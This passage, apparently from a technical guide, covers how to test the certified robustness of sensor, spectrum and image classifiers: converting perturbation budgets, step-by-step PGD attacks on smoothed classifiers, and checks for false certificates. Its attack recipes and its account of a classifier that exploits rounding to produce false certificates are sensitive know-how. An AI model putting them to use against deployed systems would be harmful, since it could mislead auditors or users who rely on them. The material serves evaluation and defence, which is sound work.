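With m = 0.8, q = 6 and R = 0.5, the safe radius is 0.053, compared with 0.4 if the software had used a fixed scale of 0.8. The tester can check whether the certificate covers a particular perturbation without this bound, by normalising the recording with and without the perturbation and measuring the distance between the results.

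Park and colleagues measured how much renormalisation changes a noisy waveform by dividing the size of the total change by the size of the added noise. The ratio stayed almost exactly at 1 when they restored the waveform's original root-mean-square level (the square root of the average squared reading). Clipping the waveform to between −1 and 1 raised it to between 231 and 272, and peak normalisation raised it to about 351.

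These ratios should not be used as conversion factors. The signal-to-noise figures in the paper imply that the recordings had a root-mean-square level of about 1, so clipping at ±1 removes much of the sound even without noise. The ratio for peak normalisation is also too large for the paper's formula, which restores each recording's original peak and so should change the recording by about as much as the noise does. A more likely explanation is that every recording was rescaled to a peak of 1.

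### Converting between norms

For a spectrum with 229 values, the factor √d that relates the two norms is about 15.1, so an ℓ2 size of 0.5 is a root-mean-square change of 0.033 per value. A limit of 0.05 on the change in each value allows an ℓ2 size of up to 0.76. To guarantee that an attack stays inside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the tester would have to limit the change in each value to less than 0.033.

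The length of a recording matters for the same reason. With σ = 0.0025, Park and colleagues found a median radius of 0.008 for both one-second recordings of spoken keywords and five-second recordings of environmental sounds. This was the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies could certify at that σ. The signal was 84 decibels above the radius for the keywords and 91 decibels above it for the environmental sounds, because the longer recordings have five times as many readings at the same average level. Their ℓ2 length is therefore √5 times greater, or 7 decibels. A radius of 0.008 allows a root-mean-square change of about 0.00006 per reading in the short recordings, but only 0.00003 in the long ones.

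After converting the sizes, the tester should compare them with the instrument's noise and with the differences between classes. In *Evaluating Limits of Machine Learning-Assisted Raman Spectroscopy in Classification of Biological Samples*, Yadav, Birkby and colleagues (2026) measured both for two chemically similar lipids. A Raman spectrum records how a sample's molecules scatter laser light. After the team scaled every spectrum to an ℓ2 length of 1, the spectra of the two pure lipids differed by at most 0.0457 at any point. For mixtures of the lipids, repeated measurements had an average standard deviation of 0.00041 within a day and 0.00047 across three days.

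A limit of 0.05 per value would therefore be about 100 times the measurement noise, and it would let an attacker turn the spectrum of one pure lipid into that of the other. Even a limit of 0.023 would let the attacker turn both into the same spectrum, halfway between them, so no classifier could be correct on both. If the task is to distinguish a pure lipid from a mixture containing 10% of the other, the two spectra differ by at most about 0.0046 at any value, assuming that spectra mix in proportion. The same problem then arises at a limit of about 0.0023.

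### Two grids of budgets

A tester can use the same maximum perturbation sizes for every input or scale them to each input's certified radius. Testing at fixed sizes, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, measures accuracy under attacks of a given strength, which the tester can compare directly with certified accuracy at the same radius r. The fixed sizes should include the instrument's normal noise level and the largest change that a plausible attacker could make.

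Budgets that are multiples of R(x) show how conservative the certificates are. A useful grid is 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times R(x). The break rate at each multiple k is the share of certified, correctly classified inputs whose predictions the attack changes within k times R(x). At 0.9, the break rate should be zero, apart from the few certificates that may be wrong given α. At 1, the attack tests the edge of the guarantee, where rounding matters most. The closely spaced multiples just above 1 help identify classifiers that fail soon after the guarantee ends, and the larger ones show how many predictions hold much further out.

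The two grids can test the same input very differently, as the table shows for the three spectra used earlier to compare the two forms of guarantee.

| Certified radius, R(x) | A fixed budget of 0.5, as a multiple of R(x) | Budget at 1.5 times R(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 1.65 |

A break rate of 20% at 1.5 times R(x) does not show how many inputs an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could get misclassified. It also leaves out every input without a certificate, which may be the easiest inputs to attack. If 30% of the test inputs have no certificate, the break rate covers at most 70% of the test set. A report that gives only break rates could therefore make a fragile classifier look robust.

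The break rate also depends on how many noisy copies the certifier used. For an input with a unanimous vote, an attack at 1.5 times the radius certified with 1,000 copies can perturb the input by up to 3.69σ, which is less than the 3.81σ radius certified with 100,000 copies. A tester should therefore compare the break rates of two classifiers only if their certifiers used the same number of copies and the same α.

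For a certificate with a fixed radius, such as an interval proof at ε = 0.1, one grid serves both purposes. The multiples above give budgets of 0.09, 0.1, 0.11, 0.125, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 for every input. The tester should also attack the inputs that failed verification, using these budgets and some smaller ones, and count those inputs separately.

The grid of perturbation sizes should extend until accuracy under attack reaches zero or the signal's true class is no longer clear. Once a perturbation can turn one lipid's spectrum into a genuine spectrum of the other lipid, a changed prediction may be correct. Larger perturbations are then useful only for checking that the attack works.

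### Overlapping time windows

Many motion classifiers read a continuous signal through a sliding window, so altering one reading can affect several predictions. If consecutive windows overlap by 75%, each reading appears in four of them, and changing one reading by 0.5 uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in each of the four. A tester should therefore state whether a budget applies to each window or to the whole recording.

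An early certificate for this setting comes from Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*. They divide the signal into items and let each prediction use the latest w items. The attacker can change the items by an average ℓ2 size of at most ε. The model adds Gaussian noise to each item and classifies the result once, without taking a vote. Kumar and colleagues prove that the attack can lower the model's expected accuracy over the whole signal by at most

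w · erf(ε/(2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.

In the proof, changing a single item by a distance t shifts the distribution of its noisy versions, which can change the probability of a correct prediction by at most erf(t/(2√2σ)). Each item affects at most w predictions, which gives the factor w. The error function rises more and more slowly, so for a given average ε, the bound is largest when the attacker changes every item equally. The bound for equal changes therefore holds however the attacker distributes them.

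Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a public set of smartphone recordings of six activities, including walking, sitting and standing. Each item contained five seconds of data, recorded as 250 time steps from six accelerometer and gyroscope channels, and each prediction used two items. They standardised the signals to a variance of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation σ between 4 and 10, at least four times that of the signals.

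With these settings, an average perturbation of ε = 1 is a root-mean-square change of only 0.026 per reading. The formula then limits the loss of accuracy to 20 percentage points at σ = 4 and 8 points at σ = 10. At σ = 4, the bound reaches 100 points when ε is about 5.4, so it no longer guarantees anything. In the experiments, the smoothed models' accuracy under attack always stayed above the certified values. Kumar and colleagues did not prove that the bound is tight, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

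This certificate covers average accuracy and doesn't give each window a radius, so a tester has to use fixed values of ε. The tester should also let the attack divide its total perturbation unevenly among items. An attacker who leaves nine items unchanged and changes the tenth by 10 makes the same average change as one who changes every item by 1, but can wait for the moment when a wrong answer matters most.

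The tester also has to decide whether overlapping windows must share the same altered readings. Kumar and colleagues prove the same bound for an attacker who changes each item once and for one who can change it again in every window. In the second case, ε is averaged over all the altered copies. In their experiments, changing each window separately made the attack much stronger. Such an attack would be realistic for someone who can edit the software's memory between predictions. Someone who shakes the sensor or interferes with its cable changes each reading only once, so every window that contains the reading must include the same change.

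Fink and colleagues require consecutive windows to share their altered readings. They look for runs of misclassified windows and treat an isolated one as spurious, because operators at CERN follow the trend over a whole scan. Their attack found errors that persisted across adjacent windows.

Overlapping windows also make a test look larger than it is. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) compared two classifiers on recordings from wearable sensors. Increasing the overlap from zero to 75% nearly quadrupled the number of test windows but provided only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about the difference in accuracy. They did not attack the classifiers, but an attack on shared readings would probably make the results for neighbouring windows even more dependent on each other. A tester should therefore base any margin of error on the number of recordings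 or people rather than the number of windows.

### Drift and other structured changes

Ordinary changes in an instrument can be large in the ℓ2 norm. If the baseline of a 229-value spectrum rises by 0.05, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.76. With σ = 0.25, 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, no certified radius can exceed 0.62, so the certificate cannot cover this change for any input. The classifier may still classify the shifted spectrum correctly.

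*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, an older study of images, suggests that smoothed classifiers may be particularly sensitive to such changes. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) altered images in ways that might occur naturally, then certified the altered images. They grouped the alterations by spatial frequency. Fog, frost and changes in brightness are low-frequency because they vary slowly across the image, while pixel noise is high-frequency. The table shows the average certified radius for models trained with Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 for ImageNet.

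| Images | Unaltered | High-frequency | Mid-frequency | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

The averages count misclassified images as having a radius of zero, so a low average can reflect wrong answers, smaller radii, or both. To check that the result was not specific to these alterations, Sun and colleagues also added single-frequency patterns with an ℓ2 size of 4 to the CIFAR-10 images. For all three training methods they tested, the average radius was below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies but much higher at high frequencies.

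Sun and colleagues attribute this to the noise used in training. Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, but natural images have very little power at high frequencies. Relative to the original image, the noise therefore changes the high frequencies much more, so training includes little low-frequency change. Training on images with more varied frequency changes and penalizing inconsistent predictions raised the average radius under low-frequency changes from 0.301 to 0.384 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.155 to 0.239 on ImageNet.

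Spectra and motion signals also vary slowly, so their classifiers could have the same weakness, but the image results do not establish this. More recent work on sensors shows that structured changes occur in practice. Yadav and colleagues found that two Raman spectrometers recorded different intensities for the same sample, and they corrected the difference with a smooth cubic curve across the spectrum. At CERN, changes in the beam affect both monitors at once. Fink and colleagues therefore give each channel one budget for the shared disturbance and another for its own electronic noise, which they set from the noise's standard deviation.

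A physically minor change in timing can also be large in ℓ2. If a single spike of height 1 arrives one sample late, the ℓ2 distance between the original and delayed recordings is √2, or about 1.41. Dynamic time warping, a distance that allows parts of a recording to stretch or shift in time, can align the two spikes and give a distance of zero. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) develops a certificate based on this distance for time-series anomaly detection.

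For drift, the tester can often describe the change with two or three physical quantities, such as an offset, a slope and a gain, and take their ranges from calibration records. Testing every combination of 101 offsets and 101 slopes takes only 10,201 runs for each spectrum and, unlike a gradient attack, covers the whole range at a known spacing. The tester should then attack some of the drifted spectra, because the certificate for the original spectrum may not extend that far and a drifted spectrum may have a smaller certified radius.

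## Running an attack strong enough to be informative

Once the tester has chosen the perturbation sizes, the result depends on how well the attack searches within them. Smoothed classifiers are harder to attack than ordinary networks because their answers come from a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. The same input can get different answers on different runs, and the vote count has no gradient for the attack to follow.

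### The attack, step by step

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which changes the input in many small steps and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. For a smoothed classifier, each step uses an average over noisy copies. To attack a spectrum x with true class c and an ℓ2 budget of r, the tester should:

1. Start with a random perturbation δ inside the budget.
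2. Draw m new samples of noise, run the m copies of x + δ through the base classifier, and average the probabilities it gives to class c.
3. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to δ, scale it to length 1, and move δ a distance η in the opposite direction.
4. If δ is now larger than r, multiply it by r/‖δ‖, which puts it back on the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T steps, then restart from another random perturbation.
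6. Choose the most promising perturbation from all the restarts and classify x + δ with new noise and the full vote. Count a success only if this vote returns a wrong class.

For an ℓ∞ budget, step 3 moves every reading by η in whichever direction lowers the average, and step 4 limits each change to between −r and r. A model with a Lipschitz or interval certificate adds no noise, so a single run replaces both the average and the vote.

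The attack uses probabilities because a tiny change in δ usually leaves all m votes the same. Cohen and colleagues averaged something slightly different, the training loss, which for one noisy copy is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. They took 20 steps of length 0.1 and used 1,000 noisy copies for each gradient. They acknowledged that this was not quite the right goal and left stronger attacks to others. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) soon presented an attack adapted to smoothed classifiers and used it in training to increase their certified robustness.

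The two averages weight the copies differently. With two classes, the average loss weights each copy's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, while the average probability weights it by p(1 − p). A copy with p = 0.01 is already misclassified, but it gets a weight of 0.99 in the average loss and only about 0.01 in the average probability. A copy with p = 0.6, which the attack could still flip, gets 0.40 in the average loss and 0.24 in the average probability. Averaging the loss therefore directs much of each step at copies that are already misclassified.

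With more than two classes, lowering the true class's share of the votes may not be enough to change the prediction. If a gas classifier gives methane 40% of the votes and divides the rest evenly among eleven other gases, methane still wins. The tester should therefore also run a targeted attack for each plausible wrong class. Each attack tries to raise the average probability of that class minus the average probability of the true class.

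The steps must also be long enough to use the whole budget. Twenty steps of 0.1 can move δ by at most 2.0, so an attack that starts at x cannot reach perturbations of size 3. Setting η to 2.5r/T makes the total length of the steps two and a half times the budget, which leaves room to change direction.

### Why the base classifier is the wrong target

Attacking the base classifier is quicker because it needs no noisy copies, but the base classifier's decision boundary can differ from the smoothed classifier's. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) perturbed a photograph until it reached the base classifier's boundary, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed classifier's prediction changed only after a further ℓ2 distance of about 4.0. A tester who stopped at the base classifier's boundary would have recorded a successful attack even though the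 smoothed classifier's prediction had not changed.

An attack on the base monitor can also miss failures of the smoothed monitor. When the vibration monitor described earlier has limits of −σ and σ, the base monitor changes its answer at a displacement of σ, but the smoothed monitor changes at 0.933σ. With a budget of 0.95σ, an attack on the base monitor finds no failure, although the smoothed monitor can fail.

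The base classifier's answer at x + δ itself also has almost no influence on the vote. With 229 readings and σ = 0.25, the noisy copies are typically about 3.8 away from x + δ. Designers usually train the base classifier on similarly noisy inputs, so it may behave unpredictably on clean spectra, which it has rarely seen.

### Confirming a success with fresh noise

An attack that checks the vote after every step has many chances to record a false success. Suppose there are two classes and the true class has 60% of the votes at every perturbation the attack tries, so the smoothed classifier's answer never changes. A vote of 100 copies will go against the true class about 1.7% of the time. With 20 steps and five restarts, the attack takes 100 such votes, and the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 80%. If the tester counts that as a success, the measured accuracy under attack will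 be too low.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found signs of this error in tests of purification defences, which use a random process to clean an image before classifying it. An earlier attack had reportedly reduced one defence's accuracy to 46.88%. When they ran that attack and retested its saved images, accuracy was 55.49% with one new random draw per image and 61.57% with 50. They warn that stopping at the first random draw that produces a wrong answer overstates an attack's success. New draws do not necessarily make an attack look weaker, however. Under their own attack, which computed exact gradients, accuracy was 45.69% with one draw and 42.75% with 50.

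Reusing the attack's noise samples for the confirmation causes a related error, because the perturbation may work only with those samples. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), again for purification defences, compared perturbations made for the same images under different fixed noise draws and found an average correlation of only about 0.08. Perturbations should depend less on the noise for a smoothed classifier that averages over thousands of noisy copies, but an attack that uses ten fixed copies could easily find one that works only with those ten.

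The tester can avoid both errors by separating the search from the confirmation, as certification does when it chooses a class with one batch of noise and counts votes with another. The tester first takes a small vote on each saved perturbation to pick the best candidate, then confirms or rejects that candidate with a single larger vote on new noise. Confirming every candidate instead would again give the tester repeated chances of error. With 100 candidates and a 0.1% chance of error for each, the chance of at least one false confirmation could be almost 10%.

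Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure suits the confirmation because it abstains when the vote is too close. At α = 0.001 with two classes, the leading class needs about 55% of 1,000 votes, or 52% of 10,000, to avoid an abstention. The tester should keep abstentions separate from wrong answers until deciding how to count them.

### Why random noise is no substitute

Testing with random noise of size 2R makes a linear classifier with many readings look more robust than it is. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance R from the input. Only the part of the perturbation that points straight at the boundary brings the input closer to it. For a random direction in d dimensions, that part averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d times the perturbation's size.

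With 229 readings, 1/√229 is about 0.066. A random perturbation of size 2R therefore moves the input towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.132R. Crossing the boundary requires a move of R, which is

R / (2R/√229) = √229/2 ≈ 7.6

standard deviations. The probability is less than one in 10¹⁵, so a million random trials would almost certainly find nothing. A random perturbation would have to be about 9.2R to cross the boundary even 5% of the time, and no size would make it cross more than half the time.

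Smoothed classifiers are especially resistant to random changes because they are trained on noisy inputs. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius R stays below 1, so a perturbation of size 2R is smaller than 2. A perturbation of size 1.9 spread randomly over 229 readings has about the same effect as increasing σ from 0.25 to 0.28.

Random noise is a useful baseline. If a gradient attack does no better than random perturbations of the same size, the attack is probably broken.

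### Checks inside the radius

The tester should first run the attack at 0.9 times each input's certified radius, where the failure probability α limits how many successes to expect. If a tester attacks 200 certified inputs and each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, at least one certificate will be wrong in up to 18% of such tests, two or more in fewer than 2%, and three or more in at most about 0.1%. Three confirmed successes are therefore strong evidence of a fault, while a single one could plausibly occur by chance.

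If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius, the tester should certify the input again with fresh noise. If the new radius is smaller than the perturbation, the original radius was probably too large because of chance in the noise sampling. If the new radius also covers the perturbation, the tester should look for a fault in the code.

A common mistake is to use different values of σ for the noise and the radius formula. If the code adds noise with σ = 0.25 but multiplies by 0.5 to compute the radius, every certified radius is twice as large as it should be. If the decision boundary is flat, an attack at 0.9 times the stated radius would then succeed on practically every input. Measuring the standard deviation of the noise that reaches the base classifier exposes this mistake.

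A mismatch can also arise if the software preprocesses the signal after the tester alters it but before the certifier adds noise. Suppose the software divides each reading by 0.1 before adding noise, and the certified radius is 0.5. If the tester perturbs the raw signal by 0.45, thinking this is 0.9 times the radius, the perturbation at the certified stage is 4.5, or nine times the radius. The certificate is valid, but the tester has attacked at the wrong stage. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to the original image and making standardisation the first layer of the base classifier.

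The theorem also assumes that the base classifier treats each noisy copy independently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards, which would produce false certificates. A sensor pipeline could break this assumption less obviously, for instance by updating a running baseline after each reading. The tester can check for this by classifying the same noisy copies in two orders and comparing the answers.

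### Rounding errors

Rounding can also invalidate smoothing certificates, not just the exact certificates discussed earlier. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so it rounds the sum of a reading and its noise, and the last digits can reveal which reading the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this. It takes a single reading and checks whether that number could result from adding noise to 210/255 (about 0.82). With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual method certifies a radius of 1.26 around 0.82, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at zero, well inside that radius.

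The trick also works on CIFAR-10 images. With σ = 1, a special classifier had a certified radius of about 3.8 for each image in the test set. Raising 512 randomly chosen colour values by 1/255, a change with an ℓ2 size below 0.09, changed the smoothed answer. A dishonest supplier who knew the test set could use such a classifier to produce impressive but false certificates.

Auditors can guard against this by certifying inputs the supplier has never seen, and by repeating some votes after changing a few readings by the smallest step the instrument can record. Random changes may reveal this fault without a gradient attack. Voráček and Hein also devised a smoothing procedure that accounts for rounding and adds almost no computing time when the inputs take a limited set of values, as digitised images do. Its certificates were very similar to the usual ones for the ordinary image classifiers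 they tested, so rounding is unlikely to explain many failures in an honestly built model.

Jin and colleagues reported much higher failure rates when they tested smoothing certificates for a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They attacked the base classifier, generated 1,000 nearly identical versions of the resulting perturbation, and counted the attack as successful if the smoothed classifier misclassified any of them. The table shows the success rates inside the certified radius at α = 0.001.

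| Noise, σ | Success with 100 copies | Success with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Rounding may have caused some of these failures, but chance probably caused many. If the true class gets 60% of the votes on average, 1,000 separate votes of 100 copies are almost certain to include a wrong majority. The lower success rates with 10,000 copies fit this explanation, because a larger vote goes wrong less often. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the certificates' failure probability. A tester could separate the two causes by repeating the vote on each successful perturbation with fresh noise and many more copies.

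### Checks outside the radius

Outside the radius, the attack should succeed more often as the budget grows. Any perturbation that works within a budget of 0.5 also fits within a budget of 0.75, so the true success rate cannot fall. If the measured rate does fall, the attack is searching the larger space badly, perhaps because its steps are too short. At each new budget, the tester should start one restart from the best perturbation found at the previous budget.

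At very large budgets, the attack's success rate should approach 100% for any classifier that uses its input. If it levels off at 70%, the attack is probably too weak to find perturbations for the other 30% of inputs. When the budget is large enough to reach another recorded spectrum that the classifier labels differently, beginning one restart in the direction of that spectrum should help the attack succeed.

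The tester should then increase the number of noisy copies, steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising. It is easy to use too few copies. When the true class has 95% of the votes, a batch of ten copies contains no wrong votes about 60% of the time, so the gradient may give little information about where the classifier is weak. More steps do not help much if each one follows a poor gradient.

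Wu and Han's *Enhancing DNN Adversarial Robustness via Dual Stochasticity and Geometric Normalization* (*Sensors*, 2025) applies several of these checks to a randomised defence, although the defence has no certificate and the data are images rather than sensor signals. The defence adds learned noise to a network's internal features and to the weights of its final layer. On CIFAR-10, their smaller network classified 92.21% of unaltered images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 82.32% under a one-step attack, 80.43% after 20 steps of PGD and 80.0% after 100. Increasing the budget to 20/255 lowered accuracy to 36.6%, and Wu and Han report that it approached zero when they removed the limit.

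A working attack should produce these results, but the number of noise samples mattered more than the number of steps. When Wu and Han averaged each gradient over 80 random draws, accuracy fell to 78.32%. Three competing defences also lost two to three percentage points compared with their results under 20-step PGD. Wu and Han did not report results for more draws, which might have lowered accuracy further.

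One result suggests that part of the evaluation was too weak. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, was 84.52%, about four points higher than under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack should normally find at least as many failures as PGD. It may have found fewer here because its standard version assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. The paper presents the 84.52% as evidence of robustness, but its own averaged attack showed that accuracy was at most 78.32%. A tester who runs several attacks should count an input as robust only if all of them fail.

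Two other studies of randomised image classifiers show how much the attack's settings can matter. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) varied the number of PGD steps, and *DRIFT* (2025) varied the number of noise samples per gradient. The table compares their results with Wu and Han's.

| Study | Setting increased | Change in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Han | Steps, from 20 to 100 | −0.4 points |
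| *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* | Steps, from 10 to 100 | −3.7 points |
| *DRIFT* | Noise samples, from 5 to 20, smallest budget | −5.8 points |
| *DRIFT* | Noise samples, from 5 to 20, larger budgets | about −19 points |

In *DRIFT*, doubling the samples from 10 to 20 still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points at a budget of 8/255, so even 20 samples may have been too few. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* used only five samples for each gradient in its PGD tests. The defence's accuracy had almost levelled off by 100 steps, falling 0.4 points after step 50, but this doesn't show how more samples would have affected it. The defences differ, so the drop in *DRIFT* can't be used to correct the other result, but it does show why a tester should vary each setting separately and then raise them all together.

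A practical rule is to double the copies, steps and restarts in turn until no doubling breaks more than one or two additional inputs in a test set of 200. With 1,000 copies, 100 steps and five restarts, each budget requires 500,000 gradient calculations per spectrum. For 200 spectra and seven budgets, that comes to 700 million calculations, which take nearly two hours if the hardware can do 100,000 a second. The tester can save time by starting with 100 copies and using the larger settings only on the inputs that the first attack doesn't break.

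Success can also level off because every run of the same attack misses the same perturbations, so the tester should add at least one attack of a different kind. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* used Square Attack, which searches by trial and error without gradients, and a transfer attack, which creates perturbations for one model and tries them on another. It also used a version of AutoAttack designed for randomized models, with averaging over the noise.

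### Black-box attacks and the number of copies

Some black-box attackers can see only the class that a system returns. An early study by Maho and colleagues tested smoothing against three such attacks on 200 ImageNet images, allowing up to 2,000 queries for each. The perturbations they found were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. An attacker with access to the model's gradients might have found much smaller perturbations, so this result doesn't show that the certificates were 30 times too small.

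In these tests, smoothing with fewer noisy copies resisted all three attacks better. The attacks find the decision boundary by binary search. They test the point halfway between a correctly classified input and a misclassified one, then repeat on the half where the answer changes from right to wrong. Near the boundary, a vote of few copies may return different classes for the same point, which sends the search in the wrong direction. The number of copies doesn't move the ideal smoothed classifier's boundary, so the extra resistance comes from errors in the attack's search.

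Maho and colleagues also found that increasing σ reduced accuracy without making the classifier much harder to attack. The best settings for deployment, a few copies and a small σ, were therefore the opposite of those that produce large certificates. Published work on smoothing had used between 100 and 100,000 copies.

A tester should confirm each success both with the number of copies the deployed system uses and with a larger vote that approximates the ideal classifier. If there are two classes and the true class has 45% of the votes, the ideal classifier is wrong every time, but a simple majority of 100 copies is wrong only about 82% of the time. If the boundary is flat, an attacker needs only 0.13σ of extra perturbation to move the true class from an even split to 45%.

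Attackers who know more than the returned class can do better. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Et Tu Certifications* that attackers who can see the certificates may find smaller perturbations.

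## What happens to accuracy outside the radius

### Attacks at 1.5 and 2 times the radius

Cohen and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier against attacks beyond the certified radius. They smoothed the classifier with σ = 0.25, certified each image at α = 0.01, and kept the images that it classified correctly with a certified radius. They then attacked each of these images with budgets of 1.5 and 2 times its own radius. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images at 1.5 times the radius and on 53% at twice the radius.

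A two-class linear classifier with exact certificates would have failed on every image at both budgets. For the ImageNet classifier, at least 53% of the images had a misclassified input within twice their certified radius, so the median ratio of D(x) to R(x) was at most 2. The other 47% were not necessarily robust at that distance, because a better attack might have broken some of them.

A better attack was certainly possible, because the 20 short steps that Cohen and colleagues took could move an image by at most 2.0 in total. With α = 0.01 and their usual 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius they could certify at this σ was 0.98, so the largest budget at twice the radius was about 1.96. The attack could use a budget that large only by moving in an almost straight line. A longer search would probably have raised the success rate at twice the radius.

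The limit on sampling may also have helped keep some images correctly classified. If an image's decision boundary is flat and lies 6σ away, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only 3.91σ, so an attack at 1.5 times that radius reaches only 5.87σ and fails.

Each image faced an attack budget scaled to its own radius, so these success rates don't measure the classifier's accuracy against an attacker with a fixed budget.

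### Why accuracy usually declines gradually

Inputs have different certified radii, so certified accuracy falls gradually as the budget grows and exceeds more of them. The table shows this for four CIFAR-10 networks that Entesari and colleagues tested with ℓ2 budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Network | No attack | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
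| Fully connected, trained to have low curvature | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| Convolutional, with layers of limited slope | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| The same design, also trained to have low curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy under a perfect attack declines in the same way, except that each input stops being classified correctly when the budget reaches D(x) instead of R(x). Suppose every image that the first network classifies correctly failed at exactly 1.5 times its certified radius. Accuracy under attack would then equal the certified accuracy at two-thirds of the budget. It would be 52.1% at a budget of 0.212, 40.8% at 0.424 and 29.2% at 0.635. Accuracy would still decline smoothly even though each image would fail suddenly.

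How steeply accuracy declines depends on how the network is trained. Low-curvature training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered images by four percentage points but raised its certified accuracy at a budget of 0.424 by about five. The network trained this way has the stronger guarantee at all three budgets, so accuracy on unaltered inputs is a poor predictor of which of two classifiers will do better under attack.

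### Sudden drops in certified accuracy

Verifying at one fixed radius gives a single certified accuracy rather than a gradual curve. If a verifier proves 180 of 200 spectra safe at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy is 90% at 0.1 and unknown at 0.12. Plotting a zero at 0.12 would show only that nobody had run the verifier at that radius.

The classifier's true robust accuracy falls only when the budget reaches the distance at which particular inputs fail, so passing ε does not by itself lower it. Those distances may be close together, especially if training rewarded the network only for passing the check at ε. Suppose the other 20 spectra are misclassified without any attack, and 120 of the 180 with proofs fail between 0.10 and 0.13. True robust accuracy would then fall from 90% to 30% over that range. Only tests at closely spaced budgets just above ε, or new proofs there, would reveal the drop.

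Randomized smoothing gives each input its own radius, but certified accuracy still drops to zero at the largest radius that the number of noisy copies can certify. If Cohen and colleagues had certified their ImageNet model with σ = 0.50 using 1,000 noisy copies of each input instead of 100,000, certified accuracy would have dropped to zero at a radius of 1.23 instead of 1.9, although the model's true robust accuracy would have been the same.

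The ordinary network's zeros in the table have a different cause. Its certificates depend on upper bounds for the network's slope and curvature, and without special training those bounds are too large to prove anything, even at 0.141. The network may well be easy to attack, but showing that would require actually attacking it.

A tester can distinguish a limit of the certificate from a failure of the model by plotting accuracy under attack on the same graph as certified accuracy. If certified accuracy drops to zero at some attack budget while accuracy under attack keeps declining gradually, the certifier has reached its limit. If accuracy under attack also collapses at that budget, and rechecking with fresh noise confirms the collapse, the model is failing.

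### A network with a small certification gap

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small. Entesari and colleagues measured it on a six-layer, fully connected network that they trained to have low curvature. The network correctly classified 56.19% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.141, certified accuracy was 47.16% and accuracy under a PGD attack was 48.46%. The gap was 1.30 percentage points, or 130 images.

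Of the 5,619 images that the network classified correctly, 903 had no certificate at this budget. The attack made the network misclassify 773 of them, or 86%, so in this case images without a certificate were usually vulnerable.

This 86% is not directly comparable to the 17% and 53% for the ImageNet classifier. Even an image with a certified radius of 0.01 counts among the 903, and a budget of 0.141 is 14 times that radius. Attacks at fixed multiples of R(x) would show whether this network's certificates are also tight for individual images.

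Low curvature helps explain the small gap. A network with little curvature behaves almost like a linear classifier near each image, so its certificates can come close to the actual distance. The result covers only one budget and a fairly small network that misclassified 44% of the images without any attack, so it may not hold for larger or more accurate networks.

Entesari and colleagues also used their upper limit on D(x) to prove that some images were vulnerable, without searching for a perturbation. They proved this for 808 images, 645 of them within the budget of 0.141. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.74%, and the range based on proofs alone is 2.58 points wide, almost twice the 1.30 points found with PGD. Published certification gaps may use either method, so it helps to check which one before comparing them.

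### Attacks on time-series classifiers

*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* reports the results of attacks on smoothed classifiers using two public sensor datasets. ChlorineConcentration contains recordings with 166 readings each, which the model sorts into three classes. CricketX contains motion recordings with 300 readings each, in twelve classes.

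The study's own method is meant to make the noisy copies' votes agree more often. During training, it sets about 10% of the readings in each series to zero, choosing different readings each time. To classify a series, it applies five fixed masks to the noisy input, averages the network's outputs and counts the result as one vote. This resembles averaging five separately trained networks, but takes about a fifth of the training time. One version masks individual readings and another masks continuous segments.

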